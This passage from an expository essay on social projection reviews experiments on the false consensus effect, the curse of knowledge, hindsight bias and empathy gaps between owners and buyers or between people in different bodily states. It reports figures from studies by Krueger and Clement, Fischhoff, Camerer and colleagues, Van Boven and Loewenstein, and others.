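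The two figures should have been close together, however. Given how widely the true percentages varied, a correlation of .18 justifies a gap of about six points, roughly half of what the students showed. A random member of the public would have been justified in showing a gap of about ten points on these statements, close to the students' actual gap. So one plausible reading is that the students gave their own answers about the weight a typical American's would deserve, and forgot that Brown undergraduates are not typical Americans. For example, 47% of a national sample had agreed with a statement about being terribly hurt by criticism or scolding, compared with 61% of the students in a later experiment.

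Students did not seem to know how typical they were, either. Some students' answers matched the national pattern much better than others', and the more typical students had reason to project more. But the correlation between how typical a student was and how strongly she projected was .003. Because everyone projected about equally, the truly false consensus effect was largest among the students least like the public.

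In their second experiment, Krueger and Clement gave 97 students only the statement about criticism. Each student said whether she agreed with it and estimated how many people would. She then learned whether another participant, supposedly picked at random from a database, had agreed. After guessing that person's estimate, she gave her own again. Half the students guessed the stranger's estimate before making any of their own, but the order made no difference.

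Students expected strangers to project. They guessed that a stranger who agreed with the statement would give an estimate about 17 points higher than one who disagreed. The gap in their own first estimates was only slightly larger, at 20 points. But they hardly allowed for the same tendency in themselves. In the final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points and the stranger's made a difference of 9.5. Students who agreed and met a stranger who disagreed had seen one yes and one no, as had students who disagreed and met a stranger who agreed, yet the first group estimated 58.9% and the second 47.2%.

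It is less clear which of the two answers they misused. If they had no idea beforehand how many people would agree, each answer should have moved the estimate by 25 points. Their own answer moved it by about that much, but they gave the stranger's far too little weight. If they thought the share lay somewhere between 20% and 80%, each answer should have moved the estimate by about 11 points. In that case they gave the stranger's answer about the right weight and counted their own as if it came from two people. Weighting the two answers unequally is an error on either assumption.

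A third experiment compared students' judgments about people with their judgments about chips. Of 319 students at Brown and the University of Rhode Island, 222 read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many Stanford students had agreed. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, and estimated again each time. The other 97 were told that an urn held red and blue chips and that every mixture was equally likely. They estimated the share of blue chips, then estimated again after imagining that they had drawn one, three and 20 blue chips.

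The students learned too slowly from the chips. After the first blue chip, three quarters of them still said 50%, when the right answer was 67%. After 20 blue chips, their average estimate was 84%, when it should have been 95%. This makes it harder to argue that the students of 1977 arrived at sensible estimates by sound inference. Most people do not treat a single chip as evidence, yet their own choice has a large effect on their estimates of what others would choose. Krueger and Clement concluded that people who project the right amount may do so for the wrong reason.

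With the sandwich boards, students who would agree gave higher estimates of how many others had agreed than students who would refuse. The gap was 20 points at the start, 17 after they heard that three people had agreed, and 15 after they heard that 20 had. For someone with no other information, the warranted gap would be 33 points, then 17, then 4. The students' gap was therefore too small at first and more than three times too large by the end. Even after hearing that 20 people had all agreed, those who would refuse thought that only 52% of Stanford students had. If that were true, the chance of 20 people in a row agreeing would be about two in a million.

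The encounters were imaginary, and a student may reasonably doubt that 20 people would all agree to such a request, or that she would meet them by chance. That could explain why estimates rose so slowly, but it explains less well why the estimates of students who would agree and those who would refuse remained so far apart, since both groups had read the same story. Krueger and Clement suggested that the thought that most people are like oneself comes to mind automatically, before any information about others.

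### When other people's choices are on display

Krueger and Clement called the bias "ineradicable" in their subtitle, but economists were less willing to accept this. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid people for accurately estimating others' choices. In each session, 16 participants made a series of choices between two options, such as taking their payment at once or waiting a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, participants saw the choices of four randomly selected others before estimating those of the remaining 11. In those rounds, people gave their own choice less weight than the choices they had just seen, the opposite of a truly false consensus effect.

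This could mean that the bias disappears when money is at stake, or that it disappears when nobody can overlook the evidence. The two economists separated these explanations in the later paper's experiment, which they ran in Bonn in 2002 with 128 students. Each student belonged to an anonymous group of four and started with €10. She could choose to hold a lottery, which took €2 from all four members and gave €10 to one of them at random. Afterwards she guessed how many of the 12 students in the other three groups had chosen a lottery, and won €15 if she was exactly right.

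In one version, the computer told her how many members of her group had chosen a lottery and how many lotteries she had won. In another, it told her only her total payoff, from which she could easily work out both numbers if she thought to do so. Each lottery cost her €2 and each win brought in €10, so a payoff of €16 meant that the group held two lotteries and she had won one. If she had chosen a lottery herself, exactly one other person had too.

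Nine of the 12 groups that saw the number of lotteries contained both students who chose a lottery and students who did not. Those who chose one gave the lower estimate in seven of these groups and the higher estimate in one. Ten of the 12 groups that saw only their payoffs were mixed, and in all ten the students who chose a lottery gave the higher estimate, by an average of 3.7 lotteries out of 12.

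The reversal in the first version arises because, within a group, students who chose a lottery saw fewer companions choose one than students who did not. If three members of a group of four choose a lottery, each of the three sees two companions who chose one, while the fourth member sees three. Anyone who looks only at her companions and multiplies by four will say 8 if she chose a lottery herself and 12 if she did not. In the five groups of this kind, the average estimate was between 8 and 9 among students who chose a lottery and between 9 and 10 among those who did not. When the economists held the companions' choices constant, a student's own choice still raised her estimate, but by less than a companion's did. Students therefore gave their own choice some weight and did not think themselves unlike everyone else.

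A third version rules out the possibility that people cling to an opinion once they have stated it. Before learning anything, 32 students guessed how many of their three companions had chosen a lottery, and 21 of the 23 who had chosen one themselves expected that at least two companions had. The students then saw the true number. All eight who had guessed too high gave estimates for the other groups that were lower than their first guess, and all 13 who had guessed too low gave higher ones.

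### Egocentrism or overlooked information

Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the bias comes from failing to process information that is not obvious, and has little to do with egocentrism. Response times and a questionnaire support this. Students who saw only their payoffs spent an average of 59 seconds on the estimate, against 77 for those who saw the number of lotteries, so they do not seem to have tried hard to calculate the number and failed. Eleven of the students who saw only their payoffs wrote that they had used the number of lotteries in their group, and ten of the eleven had worked it out correctly. Most of the others probably never thought of doing so.

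The size of the gap also fits this account. A student who overlooked the clue in her payoff has only her own choice to go on. If she has no idea how popular the lottery is, her estimate should differ by a third of 12, or four lotteries, from that of a student who made the opposite choice. The actual gap was 3.7. On that generous assumption, the students made good use of the evidence they noticed, and their mistake was overlooking the rest.

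Overlooked information cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Krueger and Clement's second experiment, the stranger's answer appeared on the screen, and students must have noticed it because they used it to guess the stranger's estimate. They still gave it less than half the weight of their own answer. The Bonn and Brown experiments differ in several ways that could matter. In Bonn, students could earn money for a right answer, their companions were real people in the same room, and few can have had settled views on an invented lottery. At Brown, students were thinking about their own sensitivity to criticism, and the other person was an entry in a database. No experiment here varied these features one at a time.

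The evidence rules out the strongest form of each explanation. People do not always overrate their own response, because the Bonn students underrated theirs when they could see their companions' choices. People also sometimes overrate it when they have not missed anything better. In both sets of experiments, they relied on their own response whenever other information was absent, hard to find or easy to discount. A person's own response comes to mind without effort, while information about other people is easier to overlook.

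Removing the bias did not make people more accurate. Of the 48 students who saw the number of lotteries in their group, six guessed the number in the other groups exactly, compared with ten of the 48 who saw only their payoffs. The average error was 3.1 lotteries for those who saw the number and 2.7 for those who did not. The economists think the students who saw their group's lotteries trusted that information too much. Four people are a small sample, and someone who assumes that 12 strangers will divide in the same proportions as her own group will often be wrong. Differences of this size among 96 students could also be due to chance.

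### When people should project more

The Brown students' estimates would have tracked public opinion more closely if they had been based only on the students' own answers. Hoch had found something similar in 1987, when he modeled how much weight people should give their own attitudes, relative to their other knowledge, when predicting someone else's. His subjects predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Among those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting their spouses.

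The results differ because the subjects resembled some targets more than others. According to Dawes, the business students' answers were negatively related to the consumers' answers, so a student who liked something had reason to expect consumers to dislike it. None of the subjects could have learned this by examining their own attitudes more carefully. Krueger and Clement cite a 1993 experiment in which students projected too much onto the general population and onto their own sex, but not onto the other sex. People evidently adjust how much they project to the group they are judging. The adjustment is crude, since a business student will count herself as part of the general population even when her tastes differ from most people's.

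Hoch also found that people who overestimated how many others agreed with them could often have predicted better by relying on themselves even more. The alternative to projecting is to use other information, such as a stereotype of the American consumer, and his subjects had trouble finding useful information of that kind and applying it consistently. A student who departs from her own view because of a bad stereotype makes her prediction worse, even if she was right to suspect that consumers differ from her.

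In a study reported in 1996, Dawes and Matthew Mulford asked students in Oregon how the majority of students at Berkeley had answered yes-or-no questions from a personality inventory. The Oregon students' predictions were quite accurate when they expected the majority to have answered as they had, but had no accuracy when they expected a different answer. Students who more often expected the majority to agree with them were also more accurate overall, even after the researchers allowed for how similar each student's answers were to Berkeley's.

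## The curse of knowledge

People's own tastes are some guide to what others think, but knowledge that others lack is not. If a cook knows how hot the green sauce is, and this makes her more confident that guests she hasn't warned will take only a little, she is making a mistake, even if they do take only a little.

### Hindsight

Research on this mistake began with judgments about the past. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others were also told that one of four possible outcomes had happened, and for most of them this was false. All the students then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

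In one group of 100 students, those who had read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Students who had read no outcome gave the Gurkhas a 21.3% chance, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

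Some of that increase could be sound reasoning. As Fischhoff pointed out, someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars should raise her estimate of their chances on hearing that they won another. So he ran two more experiments in which the outcome had no bearing on the right answer. In one, he asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than did students who had not known it. In the other, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know what had happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

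The 80 students showed hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. Among the other 94, those who had read an outcome showed the curse of knowledge, because they were judging people who knew less than they did. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) describes hindsight bias as a version of the curse that occurs within one person. Fischhoff's two groups gave similar answers, and he suggested that students who had to answer for others reported what they thought they would have said themselves. If so, they were projecting onto others a mistaken idea of what they would have thought without knowing the outcome.

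Hindsight bias also affects memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. But misremembering a forecast is different from thinking the event was bound to happen. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recalled their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

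*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which participants try to answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 people, they found an effect of d = 0.60. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found no reliable effect. Chen's study had more than ten times as many participants as Fischhoff's version of the same experiment, so it is good evidence that people struggle to ignore an outcome they know. The two failures suggest that the result depends on details of the procedure or the sample.

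### Predicting forecasts when one knows the answer

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, introduced both the name, which Robin Hogarth had suggested to them, and a simple model:

estimate = w × informed value + (1 − w) × uninformed value

The estimate is a better-informed person's guess at what less-informed people think. The uninformed value is what they actually think, and the informed value is what they would think if they knew everything she knows. If w is 0, she has set her extra knowledge aside completely, and if w is 1, she behaves as if everyone shared it.

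In principle w should be 0. Less-informed people can base their opinions only on the information they have. She has that information too, so she should expect them to believe what it supports. Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations.

One company in the experiment was Diamond Shamrock, an energy and chemicals business that earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Suppose that people who had read a January 1980 report on the company forecast, on average, that it would earn $3.46 that year. If someone who knows the true figure guesses that the average forecast was $3.56, her guess is halfway between $3.46 and $3.66, so her w is 0.5. If her w were 0.25, she would guess $3.51.

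The report shows how such a mistake can arise. It mentioned that buying a coal company had reduced Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. A reader who knows that the company went on to earn $3.66 may add 30 cents to $3.37 and conclude that any careful reader would have forecast about $3.67. The remark stands out to that reader because it explains the result, but the report also discussed oil reserves, refining and a coming recession. Fischhoff had similarly noticed that students who thought the British had beaten the Gurkhas gave more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than did students who had read no outcome.

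To measure the bias, Camerer and colleagues first had 51 students at the Wharton business school forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports like this one, and paid them $1 for each forecast within 10% of the truth. Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students received the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in. They traded certificates that each paid the 51 students' average forecast for one company, so knowing the true earnings didn't help in valuing them. With the made-up forecast, a Diamond Shamrock certificate is worth $3.46, and a trader who pays $3.56 for it loses 10 cents. The traders also guessed the average forecast before, between and after two rounds of trading, and earned 25 cents for each guess within 10% of it.

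For comparison, 32 MBA students in Chicago who knew the true earnings guessed the average forecasts without trading, earning $1 for each close guess. Thirteen of them were told the actual average after every guess, but their guesses were no more accurate than those of the other 19. Both groups' guesses were biased towards the true earnings. The traders' guesses after the last round of trading were biased about half as much, and the prices they paid also settled between the average forecast and the true earnings.

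Camerer and colleagues had 31 more Chicago students guess the average forecasts without knowing the true earnings. Their guesses scattered randomly around the right answers, so people in their position could evidently predict the forecasts from the reports alone. Knowing the earnings therefore made predictions worse, even though someone who found a report hard to interpret could reasonably suppose that the forecasters had come close to the truth and use the earnings as a clue.

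It is less clear why trading helped. Camerer and colleagues point out that less biased traders made about 56% of the bids, offers and purchases, and that traders had some idea of how well they had done compared with the others. But such a small difference in activity can hardly explain why the bias fell by half. The traders also came from another university and had taken part in market experiments before, so trading was not the only difference between the groups. The improvement was statistically reliable for only three of the eight companies.

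The stakes in these experiments were a dollar or less per guess. In Brian Mullen's 1983 study of television game-show contestants, the stakes were thousands of dollars, and the contestants still overestimated how many people shared their answers. They may have shown the curse of knowledge as well as false consensus, because whether people share an answer depends partly on whether they have the same knowledge.

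### Information projection in economics

Kristóf Madarász's *Information Projection* (2012) presents a more general model, in which people exaggerate the chance that others share their information. The w in the earlier formula can be read the same way. A trader with a w of 0.25 guesses as though one forecaster in four had known the true earnings.

Such models suggest that people will judge experts unfairly. Suppose a doctor sees nothing alarming on a blurred scan, and a clearer scan six months later shows a tumour. A supervisor who has seen both will tend to think a competent doctor would have spotted it the first time. Camerer and colleagues predicted that employers would make the same mistake, punishing people too harshly for sensible decisions that turned out badly and rewarding them too little for good results.

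The opposite mistake is to underestimate what someone else's better information means for their behaviour. *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge* gives the example of a used-car market where one car in five is good and the rest are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $5,000 and $7,500. Only the owners know which cars are good. A buyer who assumes owners of both kinds are equally willing to sell will pay up to 0.2 × 15,000 + 0.8 × 7,500 = $9,000. At that price only the owners of lemons will sell, so she pays $9,000 for a car worth $7,500 to her. Economists call her "cursed" too, which is confusing because she has less information than the seller, and her mistake is failing to ask why he is willing to sell.

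The seller in this market could make the mistake that Camerer and colleagues studied. If he wrongly assumes that buyers can recognize a lemon, he will ask for no more than $7,500, and they will not overpay. Camerer and colleagues noted that the curse of knowledge costs better-informed people money but can make a market work better, because it stops them from fully exploiting their advantage.

### Songs, sarcasm and secret feelings

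Most people are more likely to run into the curse of knowledge when they try to make themselves understood. In a Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, Newton (1990) asked students to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs, chosen from a list of 25, while others tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised three out of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers tend to hear the tune in their heads, while listeners hear only a series of knocks.

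Some of that gap may not be due to the curse of knowledge, since people who did not know the song might also have been too optimistic. In a different experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 14 people up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle and had 99 others predict how long a solver would take. The average time was 422 seconds, counting ten minutes for each person who never finished. Predictors who had seen the solution expected 216 seconds, and those who had not seen it expected 281. Even the second group guessed far too low, perhaps partly because anyone who guessed too long a time earned nothing. The curse of knowledge accounts only for the 65-second difference between the two groups.

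E-mail poses a similar problem to tapping, because the writer knows what tone she intends but the reader sees only words. Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues tested this in *Egocentrism over email* (2005). One student in each pair sent the other a series of statements, some sarcastic and some serious, and the other tried to tell which were which. Senders expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time whether they used e-mail or their voices, so they had not allowed for the loss of their tone of voice in e-mail. The partners were right 73% of the time with voices but only 56% of the time with e-mail, little better than chance.

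A further experiment, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests why. Some participants watched a video of a joke being performed live before e-mailing the joke to someone else. They overestimated how funny the recipient would find it by more than participants who had not seen the video. Since everyone sent the same text, the most natural explanation is that those who had seen the video were still hearing the performance in their heads.

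People also overestimate how well others can read their feelings, a bias called the illusion of transparency. In *The illusion of transparency* (1998), liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. In other experiments, tasters who tried to hide their disgust at an unpleasant drink overestimated how many observers would identify the drink. The 1998 paper explains the illusion by anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from their own vivid experience of a feeling. *The Spotlight Effect and the Illusion of Transparency* uses the same explanation for why people overestimate how much others notice their appearance and behaviour.

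The illusion of transparency seems to be partly a case of the curse of knowledge in which the private information is about oneself. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who were hiding their preferences overestimated how much they had given away, and that experienced negotiators who wanted to reveal some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners had understood them. Another of their experiments ruled out the curse of knowledge as the sole explanation. One possibility is that people who feel nervous are surer that it shows than they would be if they only knew they were nervous.

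*The Closeness-Communication Bias* (2011) reports that people who tried to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers think that people keep track of a stranger's point of view because they know they must, but make less effort to do so with a friend.

### Adults and the false-belief task

In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked whether adults would show traces of the error that young children make about Sally's chocolate. According to Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, they wanted to use a measure sensitive enough to detect a slight bias.

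In Birch and Bloom's story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who did not know where the violin had gone gave the red container 23% on average, and those who knew it was in the red container gave it 34%. The participants who knew also gave the blue container a lower chance, 59% rather than 71%.

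Knowledge had no reliable effect when the violin was in a container that stood somewhere else. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's knowledge biases them only when they can think of a reason the other person might act in line with it. For example, Vicki might go back to the same spot in the room without looking at the container's colour.

A difference of 11 points is modest, and it is probably an overestimate. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment in 2014 with many more participants and found a much smaller effect, so the bias in this task is more likely to be a few percentage points than 11.

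This does not cast much doubt on the larger errors in the other experiments, because the tasks differ. The story centres on Vicki's ignorance, and participants know exactly what she saw. Someone predicting how many people will recognise a song or solve a puzzle has to judge how hard it is for a person who does not know the answer, without any information that settles the question.

### Why people cannot set their knowledge aside

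Psychologists have two main explanations for the curse of knowledge. The first is that people try to suppress what they know when they think about a less-informed person, but do not fully succeed. The second applies the availability heuristic to knowledge. An answer that people have just learned comes to mind quickly, and they can easily mistake this for a sign that everybody knows it.

If the second explanation is right and a feeling of ease misleads people, they should make the error even about answers they do not know, as long as the question feels familiar. In *A 'Curse of Knowledge' in the Absence of Knowledge?*, Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017) tested this with 359 students and found that a misleading feeling of ease is enough to produce the bias. Failed suppression cannot explain this result, because the students had no answer to suppress, but it may still contribute when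 people do know the answer.

Failed suppression alone also does not easily explain how people predict others' performance on quiz questions. As Loewenstein and colleagues note, knowing the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict how many others will know it, because a surprising answer is a sign that few will. But knowing the solution to a puzzle that requires a flash of insight makes predictions worse, because the solution seems obvious once seen. If the only problem were that people could not put an answer out of their minds, knowing it should make predictions worse in both cases. The effect seems to depend on whether the answer feels obvious or surprising.

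Fischhoff proposed a third account, in which people who learn an outcome immediately combine it with everything else they know about the event, and this changes what the earlier facts mean to them. They cannot then recover their old view by ignoring the outcome, because their understanding of the other facts has changed too. The students' views on what mattered in the Gurkha war support this account, as does the remark about the coal company.

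Whatever the mechanism, people can still partly recover their earlier point of view. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome of an event first put its probability at 59% on average. When the researchers then asked the same people for a judgment in foresight, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias. By contrast, Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome had hardly any effect. Perhaps people adjust further when they have already given one answer and the second question makes the difference between the two judgments clear.

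Loewenstein and colleagues ran a good test of whether such errors are really errors. They showed 66 business students clips that alternated between two almost identical pictures. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow appeared and disappeared. Such changes are hard to notice but obvious once you know about them. The students estimated how many classmates would spot each change without help, and could earn $10 for a very close estimate.

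| What the student knew | Average estimate of how many would spot the change |
|---|---|
| Had read what the change was | 58% |
| Had not read it, but spotted it | 63% |
| Had not read it and did not spot it | 22% |

The true figure was 20%. If the students began with no idea how many would succeed, Dawes could have defended 33 points of the roughly 41-point gap between the last two groups. But that defence does not work for students who had read what the change was, because reading the answer gave them no evidence of how easily other people would find it. Their estimates were still nearly as high as those of students who had found it themselves.

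### Whether people see the bias coming

The curse of knowledge would do less harm if people knew about it and chose their advisers accordingly. In the puzzle experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues let 53 other participants choose whether to receive the earnings of a randomly chosen predictor who had seen the solution or of one who had not. Thirty-three of them (62%) chose an informed predictor, which was not a statistically significant majority. They expected informed predictors to earn $3.43 on average and uninformed ones $2.77, a statistically significant difference. In fact, informed predictors earned $1.46 and uninformed ones $1.77.

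With the alternating pictures, students could pay 50 cents to open an envelope that revealed the change. The 19 of 66 who did so all estimated so badly that they earned nothing, while the other 47 earned $1.49 on average. Hardly anyone opened the envelope if the choice came with the first clip, but 40% did if they had already seen other clips. Experience without feedback may have made the information seem more useful. Some students may have left the envelope shut because they wanted to find the change themselves or thought the answer was not worth 50 cents, and not because they foresaw the bias.

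Feedback helped somewhat. In a third experiment, 59 students chose six times between the earnings of earlier participants who had known the change and the earnings of those who had not. Each choice of an informed participant cost them 10 cents. From the third round, they learned after each choice how many people had actually spotted the change. The share who chose an informed participant rose from 22% in the first round to 37% in the second, then fell to 19% by the last. Colin Camerer had seen a similar pattern when he auctioned information about the true earnings from the market experiment to 18 people. Most were willing to pay for it at first, but very few were after four rounds.

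Outside the laboratory, people seldom get such clear feedback, and those who know the most about a subject are the obvious choice to explain it. Pamela Hinds found in 1999 that experts at using a telephone headset were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would take to learn the basics. A company that asks its engineers to write the manual may be making the same mistake as the participants who chose the informed predictors.

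People whose performance is being judged seem to have a better idea of how the curse of knowledge will affect the judgment. David Danz, Madarász and Stephanie Wang tested this in *The Biases of Others* (2018), using tasks in which people had to spot a change between pictures. Participants who judged how well others would do overestimated their success if they knew the solutions. The people attempting the tasks expected this but underestimated the size of the error.

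## Projecting preferences and feelings

The cook who knows how hot the green sauce is can tell her guests. If she makes too little food because she is full, that mistake is harder to correct. She already knows that her guests will arrive hungry, but full people tend to underestimate how much hungry people want to eat.

A cook's liking for fish is some evidence that her guests will like it, as Dawes argued, but if she is full from tasting, that is no evidence about their appetites. This makes an empathy gap easier to test for than a truly false consensus effect. Researchers can randomly put people into one of two states and ask everyone about the same third person. If the two groups' average answers differ, at least one group is wrong, and researchers don't have to work out how much weight a person's own response deserves. The error may still be defensible in people who have never been in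 the other state, since they may have nothing better to go on than how they feel now.

### Owners and buyers

People usually want more money for something they own than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and the usual explanation is that losing a thing hurts more than gaining it pleases. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) tested whether owners and buyers recognize this difference between them. They gave travel mugs to 31 of 61 students at Cornell University. On a list of prices from nothing to $10, these owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other 30 students marked the prices they would pay. The experimenter then drew one price at random and carried out the trades, so students had no reason to misstate their prices. Each student also estimated the price of the average person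 in the other role. A second study repeated the procedure with 43 economics students.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' lowest selling price | $5.40 | $6.37 |
| Buyers' estimate of that price | $4.06 | $4.39 |
| Buyers' highest purchase price | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Owners' estimate of that price | $2.93 | $3.93 |

Owners and buyers each knew that the other would value the mug differently, but they underestimated by how much. In the first study, the price owners would accept was $3.84 higher than the price buyers would pay. Each group expected a difference of about $2.50 between its own price and the other's, which is about two thirds of the true difference. In the second study, each expected a little over half.

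Some students in the first study were taking a course that had taught them about the endowment effect with a very similar mug experiment. They did no better than the others, though nobody checked what they remembered. In the second study, offering students $2 for a close estimate made no reliable difference. Neither did asking them for the estimate before their own price, so they were not just staying close to a number they had already written down.

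To see what the mistake could cost, the researchers assigned 26 students to be mug owners and another 26 to be buyers' agents. Each agent had $10 to spend on a mug for an imaginary buyer, could make one offer to one owner, and kept the change if the owner accepted. The agents offered $4.92 on average, while the owners' minimum price averaged $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. An agent who offered $6.50 would have succeeded 62% of the time and earned $2.15 on average, but the actual agents averaged 75 cents. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the agents again offered too little, but their loss of earnings was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

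Some agents were angry when their offers failed, and one shouted insults at the owners. In the repeat, students whose deals had fallen through rated possible reasons for the other person's behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7. Greed averaged 5.34, while the effect of owning or not owning a mug on how much the person liked it averaged 4.17. Roles were assigned at random, so greed cannot explain why owners as a group asked for more than agents offered. Like the refusers who thought only an unusual person would wear a sandwich board, people who underestimated a difference attributed it to character.

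Experience with one object improved agents' offers for that object only. In a later experiment, agents who learned the owner's price after each offer raised their offers over several rounds until they nearly matched what owners wanted. When the object changed, their offers fell back to where they had started.

### Thirst, cold and pain

Bodily states have a similar effect. In *Social projection of transient drive states*, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) offered a bottle of water to people entering a campus gym for at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise if they filled in a short survey. They were randomly assigned to do so before or after exercising. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water, and asked whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for them. Of those surveyed before exercise, 57% chose thirst, compared with 88% of those surveyed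 afterwards. When asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place, 61% chose thirst before exercise and 92% afterwards.

Because the hikers were imaginary, the result cannot show which group was closer to the truth. Exercise may have reminded people how unpleasant thirst is, or made them exaggerate it. But both groups judged the same hikers, and chance determined whether they did so before or after exercising.

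*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reviews this experiment along with many others. In another, people who felt mildly cold, tired or left out were more likely to call an interrogation method torture if it causes the same kind of distress. People who decide which methods to allow are seldom cold or exhausted at the time. Too much exposure can also mislead people. Those who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny than those who had copied it once, and expected it to amuse a first-time listener less.

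### An error at either step

In Van Boven and colleagues' dual-judgment model, people predict how others will react by first predicting their own reaction and then adjusting for how others differ. Errors can occur at either step. Most research on false consensus deals with the second step, because participants usually judge how others would respond to a situation the participants are in themselves.

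An experiment on embarrassment measured both errors. Some participants had a real choice whether to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience for $5, while others in the same room only imagined having that choice. Everyone gave the lowest payment they would accept to dance, and estimated the lowest payment that a randomly chosen person facing the real choice would accept.

A participant who only imagined dancing, and who gave the average answers, predicts that she would dance for $21. People who really faced the choice wanted $53, so her prediction about herself is $32 too low. She then supposes that other people are less easily embarrassed than she is, subtracts $8, and estimates that the other person would dance for $13. That estimate is $40 too low, and four fifths of the error comes from misjudging herself.

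A participant who faced the real choice had nothing to imagine in the first step, because she already knew her own price. On average, though, these participants took off $34 in the second step and estimated that the other person would dance for $19. Their error was almost as large as that of the people who had only imagined dancing. The adjustment was a mistake in both groups, since participants cannot on average be more easily embarrassed than the average participant. Being in the right state got rid of one error and made the other worse. (The researchers averaged the prices in a way that limits the influence of extreme answers, so the split in dollars is approximate.)

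Only 8% of people who were actually offered $5 to dance agreed. Of those who imagined the offer, 31% thought they would agree, and the group as a whole put the chance that someone else would at 36%.

People also seem to adjust for differences that do not matter. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) had people eat salty snacks with or without water and then judge how a lost hiker would feel. When the hiker shared their politics, 71% of the thirsty participants and 20% of those given water expected thirst to bother the hiker most. When the hiker held opposing views, the figures were 37% and 25%. Politics has nothing to do with thirst, yet people relied less on their own state when judging a political opponent.

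It is less certain that people take the two steps in that order. In one study, 79% of participants said without prompting that they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. In another, 139 students imagined the feelings of a man with testicular cancer or of a woman whose son nearly died at birth. Even students of the opposite sex reported putting themselves in the person's position to a considerable degree. When asked for similar experiences of their own, students mentioned a serious bout of flu, a boyfriend who had cheated and anger at a professor over unfair grading. People evidently try to start from themselves even when they have little relevant experience.

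In the gym study, thirst was related to people's predictions about the hikers only through their predictions about themselves, as the model implies. However, a correlation cannot show which prediction came first. People could have judged the hikers first and then given the same answer for themselves.

The best experimental test is the last of the mug studies, in which all 54 participants were buyers' agents and 29 received a mug of their own to keep. Van Boven and colleagues expected these 29 to understand owners better. They said they would want more for a mug if they were selling ($5.91, against $5.06 for agents without one), and they offered owners more ($6.24 against $5.36). But their estimates of what the owner would accept were only slightly higher ($5.35 against $4.90), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the model, those estimates should have risen along with their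 own selling price. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge how they themselves would feel than that this misjudgment produces their beliefs about others.

### Mispredicting oneself

Economists have a formula for misjudging one's own future tastes. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin propose that

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value in one's present state

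The weight α plays the same part as w in the curse of knowledge. When α is 0, a person predicts her future tastes correctly, and when it is 1, she assumes they will be the same as they are now. Suppose a plate of stew is worth 10 to someone when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.4. When she is full, she predicts that the stew will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to her tomorrow when she is hungry. When she is hungry, she predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 once she is full. Both times she predicts the direction of the change correctly but underestimates its size.

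Read and van Leeuwen (1998) found this pattern among office workers who chose a snack to receive a week later. The workers chose either when they were hungry or just after lunch, and were to receive the snack either at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry or after lunch.

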